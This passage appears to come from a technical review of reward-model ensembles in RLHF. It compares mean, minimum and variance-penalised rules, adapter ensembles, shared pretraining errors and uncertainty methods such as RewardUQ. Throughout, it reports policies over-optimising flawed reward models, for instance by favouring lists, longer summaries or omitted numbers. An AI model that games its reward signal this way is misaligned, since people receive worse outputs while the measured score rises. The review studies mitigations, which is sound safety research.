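| KL penalty λ | Share of flawed responses | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
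| Original model | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2.92 | −1.89 |

This reward model is right on 99.9% of the original model's responses. A test on such responses would hardly reveal the flaw, but strong optimisation makes nearly all responses flawed. Best-of-n has the same problem as n grows. The chance that at least one candidate is flawed is about 1% with 10 candidates, about 6% with 64, and nearly 100% with 12,500.

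### Three ways to combine rewards

Coste and colleagues compare three rules for an ensemble of reward models. The first uses the mean reward. The second uses the lowest reward any member gives, so a response scores well only if every member rates it highly. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and other papers use the standard deviation instead. With five members and a multiple of 0.5, the rules can choose different responses:

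| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | **3.0** | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | **2.72** | **2.6** |

A has the highest mean reward because one member gives it a very high score. B has the highest minimum reward, although four of the five members score C higher. The penalised rules select C, which has a high mean and little disagreement between members.

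The variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. If every score were ten times as large, C would get 28 − 8 = 20 and fall below B's 25. Penalising the standard deviation instead avoids this problem, because it grows in proportion to the scores.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so a member can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its loss. If one member's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', an ensemble that uses the lowest reward behaves like that member alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small training penalty on the square of r(x, y) + r(x, y′), which centres each pair's scores on zero.

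### Early tests with fully fine-tuned models

The first results were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries, mostly using a language model with 417 million weights. Each ensemble member had a new random output layer, and all its weights were trained on a random half of the comparisons, each counted twice. The pooled preference probabilities were well calibrated.

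Disagreement was much less informative. The two researchers used the ensemble's uncertainty to select 4,096 comparisons to train it on, each time taking the most uncertain of 16 random candidates. Neither disagreement nor total uncertainty clearly beat random selection.

To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human data and used its predictions as the ground truth for new ensembles. The rank correlation between the variance of the members' predictions and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Part of the increase is probably due to less noisy variance estimates, since their relative standard error is about 100% with three members and 22% with 42. As with *POETS*, even perfect estimates wouldn't give a correlation of 1. But Gleave and Irving judged the estimates poor and suspected that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model were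 too similar.

Coste and colleagues asked instead whether ensembles help when a policy optimises against them. They used Gao and colleagues' 2023 method, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. The gold model, which had 7 billion weights, labelled pairs of responses. Five smaller reward models learned from those labels, each with a different output layer and data order. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. The policy had 1.4 billion weights.

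The reward models had 44 million weights, and best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. No over-optimisation appeared when the ensemble's rewards were combined by taking the lowest or by penalising variance, but it did appear with the mean when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the policy considerably worse. With noisy labels, variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved towards responses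 on which the members disagreed. Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

### Adapter ensembles with an uncertainty penalty

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used adapters instead of full copies. They found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, which they attributed to a lack of diversity. To increase diversity, they stacked the five members' A matrices and added a training term that favours a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the stacked matrix's overall size. For two rank-1 adapters with rows of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are orthogonal. The term acts on the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the members' predictions will differ.

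The members also train jointly. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to their average reward, so no member has to fit the comparisons by itself, as each would in an ordinary adapter ensemble.

With Llama2-7B as the reward model, accuracy on comparisons of chatbot answers was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for five ordinary adapters and 72.0% for five diversified ones. On summaries, with a much smaller model, the three accuracies were almost equal (69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%). The paper also reports ECE, but only after rescaling each model's rewards so that the largest difference in the test set corresponds to 99% confidence. One extreme pair therefore affects every confidence value, so the ECE values (0.48 to 0.52) aren't comparable with those in other papers.

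The more important test is what happened during reinforcement learning on summaries. Even with the diversified ensemble, training on the mean reward led to significant over-optimisation. Zhai and colleagues then replaced the mean reward r with

r − β(u − ū)

where u is the members' standard deviation, ū is its average over earlier responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Over-optimisation disappeared in these runs, which used four seeds. The gold score rose, although the ensemble's own mean reward was lower. The penalty can also discourage good responses that happen to be unusual, as the paper acknowledges.

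This is the most direct evidence that adapter disagreement can protect a policy. It doesn't show how much the diversity term contributed, because the runs with and without the penalty both used diversified adapters. The ordinary ensemble did seem less useful as a warning. Its disagreement rose quickly early in training and then barely separated good responses from over-optimised ones, while the diversified ensemble's disagreement rose gradually. The paper's main comparison with standard training can't isolate the effect of the ensemble, since the reward model, the uncertainty penalty and the form of the KL penalty all differ.

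### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

In both the summary and instruction experiments, the gold model that later judged the policy also supplied the labels. This set-up leaves out biases present in human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and also measured what an ensemble loses when its members share a pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, all with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

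They then used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, or of 32 chatbot answers, and scored its pick with the others. The first model's score was higher than the others', by the margins shown in the table, because the selection favoured outputs that it overrated.

| Size of reward models | Summaries: gap to models with other pretraining | Summaries: gap to models with the same pretraining | Ratio, summaries | Ratio, chatbot answers |
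|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 0.283 | 0.077 | 27% | 36% |
| 770 million weights | 0.559 | 0.163 | 29% | 48% |
| 3 billion weights | 0.532 | 0.250 | 47% | 59% |

Models with the same pretraining exposed about a quarter to three-fifths as much overrating as separately pretrained models did. This fraction rises with size on both tasks, in line with the tentative trend Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found in the disagreement between fully trained branches. All the weights in these reward models were also trained. Adapters may expose less overrating, because they had less spread than full branches in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language model experiments.

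Differences in the final choices were smaller. A larger reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with one from the original policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for the mean of five that shared pretraining, and 90.0% for the mean of five pretrained separately. For chatbot answers, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. More cautious rules for combining the scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

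Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the reward models. The next table shows the larger model's average score for the trained summary policies. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Reward used in training | 220 million, λ = 0.1 | 220 million, λ = 0.01 | 3 billion, λ = 0.1 | 3 billion, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.07 | 2.36 |
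| Shared pretraining, mean − standard deviation | −0.36 | −1.19 | 0.81 | 2.17 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0.96 | 2.37 |
| Separate pretraining, mean − standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.96 | 1.00 | 2.40 |

With the small reward models, stronger optimisation made the summaries worse under every rule, including subtracting the standard deviation. With the large ones, scores kept rising, and the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally under the mean. But the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and probably shared some of their errors. A separate language model, not trained on those comparisons, detected more over-optimisation.

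Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for errors that even separately pretrained members shared. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they were less likely to contain errors but also less useful. Both kinds of ensemble helped only a little on this task.

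No combination rule can correct such errors, because the members agree on them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for the mean. As the number of members S grows, the policy's true reward approaches, at a rate of 1/√S, what it would be with the average reward model over all possible training runs. Adding members therefore does not remove bias in that average.

A simple model shows how much shared error matters. Suppose the true quality of 64 candidate responses and one reward model's errors follow independent standard normal distributions. The table gives the expected true quality of the response with the highest mean reward.

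| Reward models | Variance of the mean reward's error | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.20 | 2.14 |
| Five, 80% of error variance shared | 0.84 | 1.73 |
| Unlimited, 80% of error variance shared | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| One without errors | 0 | 2.34 |

A five-member ensemble with independent errors achieves 70% of the improvement a perfect reward model would give. If the members share 80% of their error variance, the ensemble achieves only 10% of it, and adding more members barely helps.

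This helps explain why ensembles looked better with gold labels than with human ones. If people slightly prefer longer summaries, every member can learn to reward length and extend the pattern to summaries far longer than any in the data. The results of Zhai and colleagues therefore support using an uncertainty penalty against errors that vary between adapters, but provide little evidence about whether it helps with biases in human preferences.

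### Adapters compared with other uncertainty methods

The most systematic current comparison, *RewardUQ* (2026), tests four methods on Qwen3 language models and on Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs:

| Method | What varies | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter ensemble | Eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own output layer | 4 billion weights |
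| Small-head ensemble | 20 small networks on top of one frozen model | 32 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks before the last layer of one fine-tuned model | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A normal distribution over the weights of one output layer | 32 billion |

Each reward model was trained on one of three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. To keep ensemble members different, the ensemble losses include a penalty that pulls each member towards its own random initial weights.

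Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u, from which *RewardUQ* builds the interval r ± βu. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and C_T and C_F of these are confident, the ranking score is

C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

For example, suppose 80 of 100 predictions are right and 40 of those are confident, while 4 of the 20 wrong ones are confident. The score is then 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37.

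The comparison also measures calibration in two ways. The first is the usual ECE of the predicted preference probabilities. The second is the bound error, which measures how far the true preference rate lies outside the predicted bounds, averaged over bins. A method that always gives bounds of 0% and 100% has a bound error of zero, but it makes no confident predictions and has a ranking score of zero.

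On Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, the adapter ensemble and the other three methods all had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. *RewardUQ* describes their calibration as similar. Across all models and datasets, the bound error was typically below 0.04.

The ranking scores differed more, but no method scored highest in every setting. When training started from ordinary Qwen3 models, adapters and dropout did better than the two methods that keep the model frozen, because fine-tuning can adapt the model's internal features to the task. The Skywork models' features already suited the task, and the frozen methods did much better with them. The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, though small heads beat it on one of the three training sets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Gains were smaller at larger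 sizes because large models were more overconfident.

One limitation of these scores as a guide to safety is that each response's reward has its own interval, and the two intervals can overlap even when every member ranks the responses the same way. If one member scores the responses 3 and 2 and another scores them 1 and 0, both put the first response one point ahead, but the prediction looks uncertain because their scores for each response differ. The training penalty that centres the scores reduces this problem.

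More importantly, *RewardUQ* includes no reinforcement learning. RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, none of which come from a policy trained to get high scores from the models under test. Starting from a Skywork model may increase the risk from shared errors, since every member then inherits the same preference training as well as the same pretraining.

### Cheaper ways to estimate reward uncertainty

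A single reward model with several output layers, or heads, can also act as an ensemble. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads on one shared network of 1.3 billion weights and used the lowest of their scores. They used a 6.7-billion-weight model as the gold standard. In reinforcement learning with three seeds, the shared network did about as well as three separate reward models, and both over-optimised less than a single model. The shared network also used less memory than the separate models and needed one pass over the training data instead of three. If three heads are enough, separate adapters may be unnecessary, but the test covered only one dataset of instructions and didn't include adapters.

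The Bayesian linear head needs only one output layer. If z is the vector of features that the frozen model computes for a response, the reward is θᵀz, where θ holds the trained weights, and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is now the strength of the prior. Suppose one feature differs by 1 between the two responses in 1,000 training pairs, another does so in only 10, and no pair differs in both. With a negligible prior, a response with a value of 1 on only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.03, and one with a value of 1 on only the second has an uncertainty of 0.32.

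This uncertainty keeps growing as a response moves further along a feature, whether or not several trained models would agree. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on methods with this sensitivity to distance from the training data, because ensemble members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. A summary twice as long as any in the training data could therefore get a high uncertainty even if five adapters all scored it too high. The method would miss the problem if the frozen features barely changed with length, and a large uncertainty wouldn't show whether the reward was too high or too low.
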